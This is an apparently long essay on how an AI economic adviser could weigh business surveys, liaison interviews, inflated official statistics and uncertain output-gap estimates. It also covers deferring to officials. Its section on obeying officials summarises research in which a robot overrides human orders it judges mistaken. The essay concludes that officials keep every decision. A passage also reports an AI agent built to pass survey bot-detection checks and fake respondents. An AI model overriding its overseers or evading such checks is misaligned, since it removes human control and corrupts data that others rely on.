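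The gain is smaller for GDP. In *Do Anecdotes Matter?*, Du, Haberkorn and colleagues (2026) studied 159 quarters from 1980 to 2019. After controlling for growth in the previous quarter, they found that a rise of 0.1 in the Beige Book's tone went with about 0.34 points more growth in the same quarter. The figure fell to 0.25 points but remained significant when they also controlled for professional forecasts, the tone of the news and the gap between interest rates. They used the last Beige Book of each quarter, which usually appears later than the professional forecasts, so part of its advantage may come from being more recent. When they forecast growth in the next quarter, the link was no longer significant once the model included news and interest rates.

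Over the 22 quarters starting in 2020, adding tone to the full set of other indicators cut the typical error in estimating current growth by about 5 percent. With so few quarters, chance could easily produce that (p = 0.16). Tone was related to growth in each District, but it explained less than 3 percent of the variation that remained after Du and colleagues removed each District's average and the national ups and downs.

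The Beige Book's information also ages quickly. Nathan Balke and colleagues added its text to an index of US economic activity, as Diebold (2015) discusses in *Balke et al. on Real-Time Nowcasting*. The text added information on the day of release, especially in recessions, but little three weeks later, when other data had caught up. The edition of November 25 should therefore be useful to an adviser on December 1 but add little by Christmas.

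### Australia's test on wages

In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, RBA researchers tested whether interviews with companies improve estimates of wage growth in the current quarter, which official figures show only seven to eight weeks after the quarter ends. They started with an equation the bank already used to estimate wage growth from its previous value, unemployment, underused labour and expected inflation. They added 22 measures taken from the interviews, along with each measure's value in the previous quarter. The measures include how often companies talked about the labour market, the tone of those discussions, and the wage increases companies reported giving. Language models extracted several of the measures from the interview notes.

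That makes 44 extra variables, and the first estimate used only 36 quarters of data. An ordinary regression can fit such data perfectly and still forecast badly. Here its errors were more than eleven times those of the original equation. The researchers therefore used the lasso, a method that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The table gives the root mean squared error for quarterly wage growth, in percentage points, over 39 quarters from early 2015.

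| Method | To the end of 2019 | To September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original equation | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Original equation with the lasso | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Lasso with interview measures added | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| Estimate the RBA published | 0.069 | 0.133 |

Before the pandemic, most of the improvement came from the lasso, and the interviews added little. Over the whole period, the interviews account for about three quarters of the improvement. In the year to September 2022, when staff were scarce, the original equation estimated wage growth at 2.7 percent, against an actual 3.4 percent. The interview measures would have cut that error from 0.7 percentage points to about 0.2.

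The bank's own staff still did better over the whole period because they judged the first half of 2020 much more accurately. They also finish their estimate about a month after the model does, so they have more information. For wages, the most useful information from the interviews was numerical. The lasso never used about 40 percent of the variables, but in every quarter it used the wage increases that companies reported and a staff score for expected wages.

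The language models used in this test did not exist for most of the period it covers, so they may have learned from information that was not available at the time. A check using only keyword counts produced similar but slightly smaller gains. Anyone who tests an AI adviser on old Beige Books needs a stricter check for look-ahead bias.

### When the contacts are unlike the economy

The Cleveland Fed's survey focuses on industries that react strongly to the business cycle and interest rates, and manufacturers are the largest group. This makes the survey useful for early warning, but it doesn't represent the whole economy, since manufacturing employs fewer than one in ten US workers. Australia's interviews include few small firms. The Beige Book mostly leaves out households. A Minneapolis Fed economist said in Marketplace's *Fed’s Beige Book in focus as conversation about diversity continues*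 (2020) that retailers can describe all their customers at once, while a few dozen consumers could hardly represent millions of households.

The adviser can check whether its contacts are representative by comparing their mix with that of the economy, and can then reweight the answers. Suppose 100 of 250 respondents are manufacturers. Of these, 20 percent report rising demand and 50 percent report falling demand, so their index is −30. Of the other 150, 45 percent report a rise and 25 percent a fall, so their index is +20. The combined index is 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 20, or 0. If manufacturing is really a tenth of the economy, the reweighted index is 0.1 × (−30) + 0.9 × 20, or +15. Random sampling error for 250 answers like these would be only about 5 points, so in this example choosing representative contacts matters far more than adding more of them.

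Reweighting can't correct for people who weren't surveyed. As in the payroll survey, closed firms don't respond, and the remaining firms may have gained customers from them.

### Politics and mood

The economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou found that Americans are more optimistic about the economy when the party they support holds the presidency, and that this effect has grown over time. After the elections of 2008 and 2016, expectations shifted sharply along party lines, but spending records showed no matching change.

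The University of Michigan publishes its consumer sentiment index separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If sentiment changes just after an election, with the two parties moving in opposite directions and independents staying the same, the adviser should suspect a political cause. It should also check that each party's share of respondents hasn't changed, since that alone could move the overall index.

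Mood can also diverge from spending for other reasons. In June 2022 the Michigan index fell to 50, a record low at the time, but consumer spending grew that year even after adjusting for inflation. In 1994 Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox found that past sentiment on its own explained about 14 percent of the variation in US consumption growth, but far less once they included other economic data.

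Answers to questions about actions are safer to rely on than answers to questions about feelings. A manager who is worried about the economy may still have hired ten people last month, and the adviser can compare that hiring with later job figures. The adviser should also test regularly whether tone still moves with output. The Cleveland researchers found a break in that relationship by comparing the years before and after 2021, and the break did not show up in the model's long record.

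### Officials who report what their superiors want

Contacts of the Fed, the Agents and the RBA have little to lose by giving bad news, unlike local officials who report on their own performance. The Minneapolis Fed, for example, promises its contacts confidentiality so that they will be honest.

The worst known case is China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid growth that began in 1958. Local leaders competed to announce record harvests, and the government put grain output for 1958 at 375 million tonnes. It cut the figure to 250 million the following year, and the official figure is now 200 million. The state relied partly on the inflated claims when it decided how much grain to take from farmers. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 40 percent of it, up from about 25 percent in 1957. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range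 from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

Provincial leaders' ambition made this worse. James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that provinces took more grain when their leaders were close to promotion to full membership of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

An outsider could have doubted the 1958 figure, because the 1957 harvest was about 195 million tonnes and output could hardly have grown by 92 percent in a year. More reports would not have helped, because officials across the country had the same reason to exaggerate. A better check uses data that officials do not control, such as satellite measurements of lights at night. Luis Martínez compared countries' reported GDP growth with the growth of their lights and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, true growth of 4 percent would appear as 5.4 percent. Lights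 are a crude measure of output, however, and would miss a change in services.

### Survey answers written by AI

Language models have created a newer problem for online surveys. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that about a third of participants on one research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. AI-written answers tend to resemble one another, so an adviser that summarises them may overestimate how much respondents agree.

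Survey answers may also come from AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as a person with a set age, education and background. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls were close, and moving a consumer index would take more fake answers, but a trader who wanted to move one by a point or two could afford thousands.

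The risk of AI-written answers is greatest in surveys that anyone can volunteer for. Michigan invites people at randomly chosen addresses, so a fraudster can't simply sign up, although an invited household may still use AI to write its answers. The Minneapolis Fed lets businesses join its regular survey by scanning a code with a phone, and it surveys workers through YouGov, a polling company with a large panel of online volunteers. Surveys that rely on volunteers need checks outside the questionnaire, because good prose and consistent answers no longer show that a person wrote them.

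One check is to compare the headcount a business reports with its tax or insurance records. Another is to phone a random sample of respondents and ask the same questions again. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the online results are suspect. Australia's interviewers speak to their contacts directly, which is slow and expensive but makes it much harder to pass off a fake company as a real one.

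## When the adviser should defer to people on the ground

On July 3, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a gain of 147,000 jobs for June. Suppose the adviser also has recent reports from businesses it has already vetted, and more of those businesses cut staff in June than added staff. Deferring to the people who sent these reports could mean three things. The adviser could count the reports as evidence and lower its estimate somewhat. It could adopt their belief in place of its own and tell officials that hiring had nearly stopped. Or it could leave the decision to a human, whatever its own estimate is.

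An adviser that counts a report as evidence still judges how much the report matters, so it isn't deferring in the strict sense. People often call this deference anyway, and they tend to switch between meanings of the word when they argue about trusting local people. An adviser can defer in one sense without deferring in another. It can leave an interest rate entirely to officials while disagreeing with them about how many jobs June added. It can also take a factory owner's word about the factory without wanting the owner to set interest rates.

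### The case for adopting the contacts' view

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends adopting another's belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this account an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for believing something, and it would do so whatever the authority happened to believe. The case for treating businesses and households as authorities of this kind runs:

1. Local people know things that no statistic contains.
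2. They know them before the statistics come out.
3. The adviser has no way of checking what they say.
4. So the adviser should believe what they believe about the economy.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the classic support for the claim about local knowledge. Its examples are small and practical, such as a half-idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or a ship sailing with an empty hold. Such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters.

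The objection to deferring is that the adviser's question is itself statistical. A plant manager may know everything about one plant and still not know whether the country added 20,000 jobs or 130,000. Hayek grants much of this. The "man on the spot", his term for the local decision-maker, cannot decide from knowledge of the immediate surroundings alone and needs information about the wider economy, which in Hayek's account comes mostly through prices. Hayek wants local people to make the decisions that depend on local facts. No local office can set a national interest rate, but a finance ministry sending emergency loans to a flooded region could let local offices choose which firms get them. It would need to audit the offices, since they may have their own reasons to favour some firms.

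Reports from people on the ground do arrive sooner than official figures, and this matters most when those figures are missing. But early reports can be wrong. The Beige Book's tone pointed to recession in late 2022 and again in late 2023, and none came. A false alarm in one year doesn't make the reports worthless in another, but that only justifies giving them some weight, not adopting their conclusions outright.

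A claim that nobody can check would normally deserve less trust. But the adviser has never seen the shop floor, so in a single conversation its doubts have no better basis than the contact's word. Over several years, the adviser can compare what a group of contacts reported with the figures that came out later, and learn how far to trust them.

The argument supports accepting a contact's word on a narrow range of matters, mainly what the contact did or saw. If an owner with no motive to mislead reports closing a plant with 400 workers, the adviser should stop assuming the plant is open. The argument doesn't support accepting the owner's view of the national economy, which the owner formed without the payroll survey, the import figures or the other 250 interviews, and might well revise after seeing them.

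Zagzebski's condition that content doesn't matter is also hard to accept for economic reports. When Chinese officials claimed in 1958 that grain output had nearly doubled in a year, the claim itself was a reason to stop trusting them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) recounts other philosophers' criticisms of the replacement view. One reply, *to preempt or not to preempt*, concludes that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them is a good general policy. That seems right here, and for most reports the practical question is how much weight the adviser should give them alongside its own reasons.

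### How much a report should move the estimate

Contacts rarely report a national number, so the adviser has to convert what they say into one. Suppose that over past years the percentage of contacts adding staff, minus the percentage cutting staff, has followed this line (the numbers are invented):

index = −25 + 0.25 × job growth in thousands

The index for June is −20, which corresponds to growth of 20,000 jobs. The index typically misses the line by 24 points, which is an error of 24 / 0.25 = 96 thousand jobs. The adviser should fit the line to predict the index from job growth, because an equation that predicts job growth from the index would already pull its estimate towards the average month, and the next step would do so again.

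That step uses the earlier weighting formula for a first print, so the report's weight is the adviser's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. After the June first print, the adviser's estimate was 130,000 with a standard deviation of 48,000. In thousands, the report's weight is 2,304 / (2,304 + 9,216), or 0.2. The report is 110,000 below the estimate, so the estimate falls by 22,000 to 108,000. The remaining variance is 0.8 × 2,304, which gives a standard deviation of 43,000.

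On August 1, BLS cut its estimate of June job growth to 14,000. The invented contacts' figure of 20,000 was almost exactly right, and an adviser that had simply adopted it would have looked very accurate. But over many months that adviser's typical error would be 96,000, more than twice the 43,000 of an adviser that weighed the reports. The weighted estimate still missed badly in June, by 2.2 standard deviations instead of 2.4.

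How much weight the contacts' reports should get depends on how good the official evidence is, and the table shows this for the same contacts. The last row covers a month like those of the 2025 shutdown, when the adviser has only its forecast.

| Official evidence | Estimate without reports | Standard deviation | Weight on reports | Estimate with reports | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
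| First print, noise of 60,000 | 130,000 | 48,000 | 0.20 | 108,000 | 43,000 |
| First print, noise of 93,000 | 120,000 | 61,000 | 0.29 | 91,000 | 51,000 |
| None published | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.41 | 67,000 | 61,000 |

The argument from speed is partly sound, because reports from people on the ground deserve about twice as much weight before the job count comes out as they do afterwards. Giving them that extra weight doesn't require anyone to decide in advance to trust them more.

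The formula assumes that the contacts' errors are unrelated to the adviser's. They may not be. The payroll survey and the interviews both miss firms that have just shut down, so in a bad month both are likely to be too optimistic. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the best weight on the report becomes

weight = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_C) / (σ_A² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Aσ_C)

where σ_A is the adviser's standard deviation and σ_C the contacts'. At ρ = 0.2 the weight drops from 0.2 to 0.14 and the estimate is 114,000. At ρ = 0.5 the top of the fraction is zero, and the adviser should ignore the number the contacts imply, even though they are honest and reasonably well informed.

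The adviser will seldom know ρ or σ_C well. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how a forecaster can safely use another source without knowing how good it is. Their forecaster is a person looking at an AI prediction, but the mathematics is the same with the roles swapped. If the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the other source has at least some minimum connection to the truth, putting a small fixed weight on its new information is guaranteed to improve the forecast on average. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the other source is good enough, and the forecaster's own estimate noisy enough, to make up for the correlation.

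They then compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found positively correlated errors. Prompting the model to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. An adviser built on a language model should therefore expect to share some mistakes with its contacts, perhaps because both have read the same news. It should favour the smaller weight.

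### Why many contacts may be worth only five

It is tempting to think that 250 contacts who agree must be right. Whether they are depends on how much their errors have in common. Suppose each contact's error has variance s² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Then the average of n contacts has variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The second part shrinks as n grows, but the first part stays the same. At ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average never falls below a fifth of one contact's, so averaging any number of contacts is no more accurate than averaging five independent ones. The table uses an error of 215,000 jobs for one contact, so the error of the average can't fall below about 96,000, the figure in the example.

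| Contacts | Equivalent number of independent contacts | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 215,000 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 114,000 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 100,000 |
| 250 | 4.9 | 97,000 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 96,000 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general case in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". An adviser that ignored the correlation and treated 250 contacts as independent would wrongly put their error at about 14,000 jobs, give them a weight of 0.93 and cut its June estimate to 28,000.

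Contacts' errors are correlated when the contacts sell to the same customers, follow the same news or have all had a wet June. The adviser can check past rounds to see whether the average of 50 contacts had a smaller error than the average of 10. If it was barely smaller, more interviews of the same kind won't help, but a second group with unrelated errors will help a great deal. Averaging two such groups, each with an error of 96,000, would reduce the error to 68,000, which no number of extra contacts in the first group could achieve. Staff at unemployment offices might be such a group, since they meet the workers whose employers have stopped answering surveys.

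### Counting the same survey twice

The most extreme case of correlated errors is a source that appears twice. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are correlated because they share information. An AI adviser has many chances to run into this problem, since published nowcasts already use business surveys and a web search will return the same Beige Book in a dozen news stories.

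Suppose the adviser has already used its contacts' reports to reach an estimate of 108,000, and then finds the same interviews summarised in another document. If it applies the formula again, the weight is 0.17, the estimate falls to 93,000 and the standard deviation falls to 39,000, even though the second document contains no new evidence.

The clean way to avoid counting a survey twice is to rerun the nowcast without it and then add it once. If the adviser can't rerun the nowcast, it should keep only the part of a report that its existing estimate doesn't already predict. Byun and Wilder build their safe rule the same way. When the survey is already in the nowcast, that part is usually the report's explanation of the change. For example, a ten-point fall in an index wouldn't show that the layoffs came from one bankrupt supplier.

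### Obeying officials who may be wrong

Deference to officials raises a different problem, because they have the legal power to decide and they sometimes decide badly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple version. A robot works for a person whose preferences it doesn't know. In each round the person orders an action, sometimes the wrong one by their own standards, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. If the robot always obeys, it can do no better than the person. It can instead treat each order as evidence of what the person wants and take the action that looks best given all the orders so far. If its model is right, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and always obeying is the best policy only if the person never errs.

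This result assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about, so it gives only limited support to an AI system that overrules officials. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model with some relevant features missing. It then obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did little harm and made the robot more obedient.

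A rate-setting committee may be acting on concerns that are missing from the adviser's model, such as a bank's confidential troubles or a promise the committee made in the spring. When officials choose something that makes no sense in the model, a gap in the model is a likely explanation. Milli and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. Their robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often its own reading of a person's first order would have led it to the same action. If the match is poor, it treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. An adviser could similarly compare its recommendations with officials' choices, although at eight meetings a year, ten decisions take more than a year. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards obedience for now and think that machines should eventually judge when to obey.

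Their model leaves out accountability. Voters and legislatures can question a finance minister about a bad decision, and that would be a reason to leave the decision with the minister even if the adviser were usually right.

Deferring to officials need not waste what the adviser has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a rational human can make the whole decision at no loss if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But an official with an hour and a twenty-page briefing can't be told everything. When the adviser leaves something out of the briefing, it has in effect decided that point itself, and disagreements between sources are easy to leave out.

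### Learning when to hand a case over

Other research trains a model to decide whether to answer each case or pass it to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains two parts together, one that predicts and one that decides whether to hand over the case. The method needs only samples of the expert's past decisions, along with the right answers. The system is penalized when whoever answers is wrong, so ideally it hands over the cases that the expert is more likely than the model to get right.

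Learning to defer needs stable conditions and many cases where the right answer is known. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes recorded expert answers and fixed conditions, and notes that its analysis does not cover changes in how experts behave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) drops the assumptions of a fixed dataset and a fixed set of experts. Neither helps with interest rates, where the right answer is unknown because nobody can observe what inflation would have been if the Fed had chosen differently. The method could suit frequent tasks with checkable answers, such as deciding which interview notes a person should read in full.

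*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. The combinations beat people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

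Those experiments predate current models, but newer ones had similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a system that passed questions to people when the AI was unsure. It scored only 69.3 percent, against 68.9 percent for the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used 3,957 questions on which people and an AI did about equally well. On 12.7 percent of all questions, people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent. The methods tested averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone, even when the best version was picked for each test.

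Shi and colleagues also found that people did worse on questions the AI got wrong if they had seen its suggestions. Groups working unaided were right 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for groups who saw the AI's top three answers. The comparison doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the difference, and the participants were online workers, who know less about their questions than a plant manager knows about the plant. Still, interviewers should take down a contact's account, and officials should write down their own view, before either sees the adviser's estimate, because doing so takes little effort.

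Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically that a human and a machine together outperform each alone only if one of them catches the other's errors. They discuss what psychologists call broken-leg cases, named after the example of a formula that predicts someone's weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg they have just broken. They also describe a "dominance trap", found in seven medical datasets, in which a much stronger algorithm can discourage people from correcting it.

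Economic advice has broken-leg cases too, in which someone knows an important fact that the adviser doesn't. Anyone in the path of the September 2017 hurricanes could have explained that month's reported job loss, because restaurants had closed for a couple of weeks. Someone who knows about the hurricane will improve the adviser's estimate, though adjusting it on a hunch will probably make it worse if the adviser is the better forecaster. Officials should therefore be free to change the estimate, and the adviser should ask them what they know that it doesn't.

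### A rule for using reports

Before averaging a report into its estimate, the adviser should check whether the two are compatible:

conflict = gap between them / √(adviser's variance + report's variance)

In the June example this is 110 / 107, or about 1, which is an ordinary disagreement. Suppose instead that the contacts had implied a loss of 150,000 jobs. The conflict would be 2.6, which should happen by chance less than once in a hundred months. The formula would still return an estimate of 74,000, a mild slowdown that neither source reported. More likely, either the contacts are badly unrepresentative or the survey has missed a wave of closures, and officials would want to respond very differently to each. A threshold of 2 is a reasonable start, and the adviser should set it before seeing the reports.

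| What the adviser has | What it does |
|---|---|
| A contact's account of the contact's own actions | Accepts it, unless records contradict it or the contact gains from misreporting |
| Reports on general conditions, conflict below 2 | Moves the estimate by the weighting formula, once |
| A survey that is already in the nowcast | Leaves the estimate alone and passes on the explanations |
| Conflict above 2 | Shows officials both numbers and the likely reasons for the gap |
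| Reports that a figure doesn't mean what it usually means | Shows officials the report next to the figure |
| Severe distress in one region or industry | Shows it separately, even if the national estimate hardly moves |

Officials make the decision in every case, even when the adviser is confident and the contacts agree with it. They also judge how much unemployment is worth risking to bring inflation down, which no survey can settle, and choose which sources may affect the estimate. If they overrule the adviser, it should help them carry out their decision and record the disagreement. The adviser's estimate of June's jobs should stay at 108,000 unless officials have told it something new about June.

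## Turning an uncertain estimate into a recommendation

Officials who set interest rates want a recommendation as well as an estimate of job growth. The same estimate, such as 108,000 jobs added in June, can lead to quite different advice depending on how the adviser allows for possible errors in it.

A common starting point is the Taylor rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Fed targets. It has two inputs, inflation and the output gap. The output gap is the difference between actual output and potential output, which is the output the economy can sustain without rising inflation. Economists give it as a percentage of potential, and a negative gap means slack, such as idle workers and factories. With p for inflation over the past year, the rule is

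i = 2 + p + 0.5 × (p − 2) + 0.5 × gap

The Taylor rule recommends an interest rate of 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × the output gap, all in percent. The first 2 is Taylor's assumption about the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, and the 2 in brackets is the inflation target. If inflation is 3 percent and the first estimate of the gap is −2 percent, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1, or 4.5 percent. If economists later revise the gap to 0, the rule gives 5.5 percent, so the original advice was one percentage point too low. An adviser that had counted only half of the first gap estimate would have used −1 and recommended 5.0 percent, which is half a point too low.

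### How far the rule's advice moves

A single revision to GDP growth has little effect on the interest rate the rule recommends. The upward revision of 0.9 points to annualized growth for July to September 2026 adds about 0.2 percent to the level of output. If potential output stays the same, the output gap rises by 0.2 points and the recommended rate by 0.1 points. Revisions that build up over several quarters matter more. Britain's revision of September 2023 raised the estimated size of the economy at the end of 2021 by 1.8 percent of its pre-pandemic level, which on the same assumption would have raised the recommended rate by 0.9 points.

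The bigger difficulty is potential output, which no agency can observe. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (1997) calculated what the rule would have recommended from 1987 to 1992 using the figures available at the time. He took each quarter's inflation and output from the forecasts that Fed staff prepared for the rate-setting committee, and potential output from the estimate the Fed was then using. He compared these recommendations with what the rule gives on data from late 1994. The differences between the two had a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points and reached nearly 2 points. Quarterly changes in the actual federal funds rate had a standard deviation of only 0.54 points. The output gap averaged −1.25 percent in the real-time data and −0.23 percent in the later data, so the real-time recommendations were usually too low.

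The Taylor rule owes much of its reputation to how closely it matched the Fed's decisions in those years. The gap between its recommendations and the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points on the revised data and 0.68 on the real-time data. Predicting no change in the rate each quarter would have been more accurate than using the rule with real-time data.

Revised data can also lead people to explain a past decision wrongly. On revised data, the Fed's interest rate in 1992 was below the one the rule prescribed, and some observers explained this as a deliberate response to trouble in the financial system. But the recovery looked much weaker in the figures the Fed had at the time, and on those figures its rate was above the rule's all year. An AI adviser that learned its economic history from later books and articles may well repeat such explanations.

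Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Monetary policy in real time situations* notes that some studies, including one by Ben Bernanke and Jean Boivin, found little difference between real-time and final data. Another of those studies used "quasi-real-time" data, which are revised figures cut off at each past date and so leave out revisions to the figures themselves.

### Why estimates of the gap change

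Most of the error in real-time estimates of the output gap comes from estimating trend output rather than from the GDP figures. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001), Orphanides and van Norden estimated the US gap in eight ways, from a straight line through past output to models that also use inflation. They applied each method to the data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, and again to the data available in early 2000. For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical size of the final gap. Five methods gave the wrong sign in more than 40 percent of quarters, showing slack when the economy was above potential, or the reverse.

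The output gap is hardest to estimate at the end of the series. If output falls this quarter, the fall may be a temporary slump, which widens the gap, or a lasting drop in what the economy can produce, which leaves it unchanged. Only data from later quarters can show which it was. During the 1975 recession, the straight-line method showed a deep slump, but the same method applied to the data available in 2000 put the economy of 1975 roughly at potential. Revisions to the published output figures usually changed the gap by less than 2 percentage points, and Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time estimates of the gap would be unreliable even with perfect data. Adding inflation to the models didn't help.

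Adding unemployment helps, probably in part because BLS hardly revises it. Barbarino, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?*, found that a model using only GDP got the sign of the output gap right in 65 percent of quarters from 1965 to 2018. Adding unemployment and inflation raised this to 83 percent and halved the typical revision. The Fed staff's estimates have also become much steadier. From 1975 to 1997 their typical revision was 1.85 times as large as the usual variation in the gap, and from 1998 to 2013 it was about half as large. The later figure is somewhat too low because Barbarino and colleagues measured revisions only up to the end of 2013, when there had been little time to revise the latest quarters.

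An adviser should prefer output gap estimates that use unemployment data. It should also note the method behind each estimate in its dated record, because different methods can produce estimates several percentage points apart from the same data.

### The dispute over the 1970s

US inflation rose from low single figures in the mid-1960s to more than 10 percent in the 1970s. On revised data, the Taylor rule would have called for much higher interest rates than the Fed set, and Taylor argued that following the rule would have avoided the inflation. Orphanides (2000) repeated the exercise in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, using the figures the government published at the time. With those figures, the rule recommended rates close to the ones the Fed set throughout the decade.

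The main reason was the official output gap, which, compared with later estimates, overstated slack by about 2 points in 1969 and by more than 10 points in 1975, making the rule's rate more than 5 points too low. Officials assumed that the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy could sustain without rising inflation, was 4 percent, while later estimates put it at about 6 percent. Economists at the time used a rule of thumb called Okun's law to count each point of excess unemployment as 3 points of output gap, so this mistake alone accounted for about 6 points of the error. Officials were also slow to notice that productivity growth had weakened, and the output figures were too low. Official figures also understated inflation, by more than a point in the two years before it surged in 1974.

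A lasting error of this kind raises inflation even if the central bank follows the rule exactly. Suppose the true gap is 0 but the adviser believes it is −6. Inflation is steady only when the interest rate equals 2 + p. The rule gives 2 + p + 0.5 × (p − 2) − 3, which equals 2 + p only if 0.5 × (p − 2) is 3, so inflation settles at 8 percent instead of 2.

*Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) makes the same case with Fed staff forecasts, which underestimated inflation by about a point on average from 1969 to 1979. It concludes that the Fed would have done better to concentrate on stable prices and stop steering the economy towards a potential output it couldn't measure.

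Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2009), in *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation*, accept that a fair test needs real-time data but say that Orphanides chose the wrong real-time gap. Taylor had already objected that the official estimates were political and that serious analysts, including the Fed's chairman Arthur Burns, ignored them. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell went through research published in the 1970s and found that by 1975 economists had largely settled on a natural rate of 5.5 percent, well above the official 4. They then compared several gaps for the two quarters when unemployment peaked:

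| Estimate of the gap | October to December 1971 | April to June 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Official, at the time | −6.7 | −16.2 |
| Okun's law with the natural rate from published research | −2.4 | −10.2 |
| Straight-line trend through past output | −2.2 | −10.8 |
| Smoothed trend (Hodrick-Prescott filter) | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Congressional Budget Office, revised | −1.3 | −5.0 |

Replacing the official gap with the one from published research raises the rule's interest rate by about 2 points in the first case and 3 in the second. With gaps of this size, the rule's rate is consistently higher than the one the Fed set. Using the straight-line gap, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell estimated that the Fed raised rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation, while the rule calls for 1.5, and that it responded more strongly to slack than the rule does.

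Records from the time suggest that the Fed believed the official gap early in the 1970s and discounted it later. In August 1970 the rate-setting committee split evenly before choosing to cut rates, and one governor justified the cut by a projected gap of 5.5 to 6 percent, close to the official view. But in 1976 the Fed kept its rate about 2 points above what the rule prescribed using official figures. A gap 4 points smaller would imply that higher rate, and in January 1977 the government reduced its estimate of the 1976 gap by 4 points.

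Whoever is right about the Fed, the best research of 1975 also overstated slack. Its gap of −10.2 is twice the revised figure of −5.0, enough to make the rule's rate 2.6 points too low. An adviser with all of these estimates would at least have seen that they disagreed by 10 points. (The smoothing method behind the smallest one did not exist until the early 1980s, but an adviser today can run it in seconds.)

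### Acting on the best estimate as if it were certain

The simplest way to turn an uncertain gap into a recommendation is to ignore the uncertainty. Under some conditions this is the best policy, a result economists call certainty equivalence.

Suppose the gap is g on the adviser's best estimate, with variance σ². The central bank can cut its interest rate by c points, and each point raises output by k percent. If k is known, the average squared gap after the cut is

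(g + k × c)² + σ²

σ² doesn't depend on the cut c, so the best cut makes the first part zero, which gives c = −g / k. With a gap of −2 and k = 1, the best cut is 2 points, however uncertain the adviser is about the gap.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The economy responds in proportion to policy, so a cut of 2 points does twice as much as a cut of 1.
- Errors cost the same in either direction, and the cost grows with the square of the error.
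- The uncertainty is about the state of the economy, and the effect of policy is known.
- The estimate uses all the available information and doesn't lean one way.

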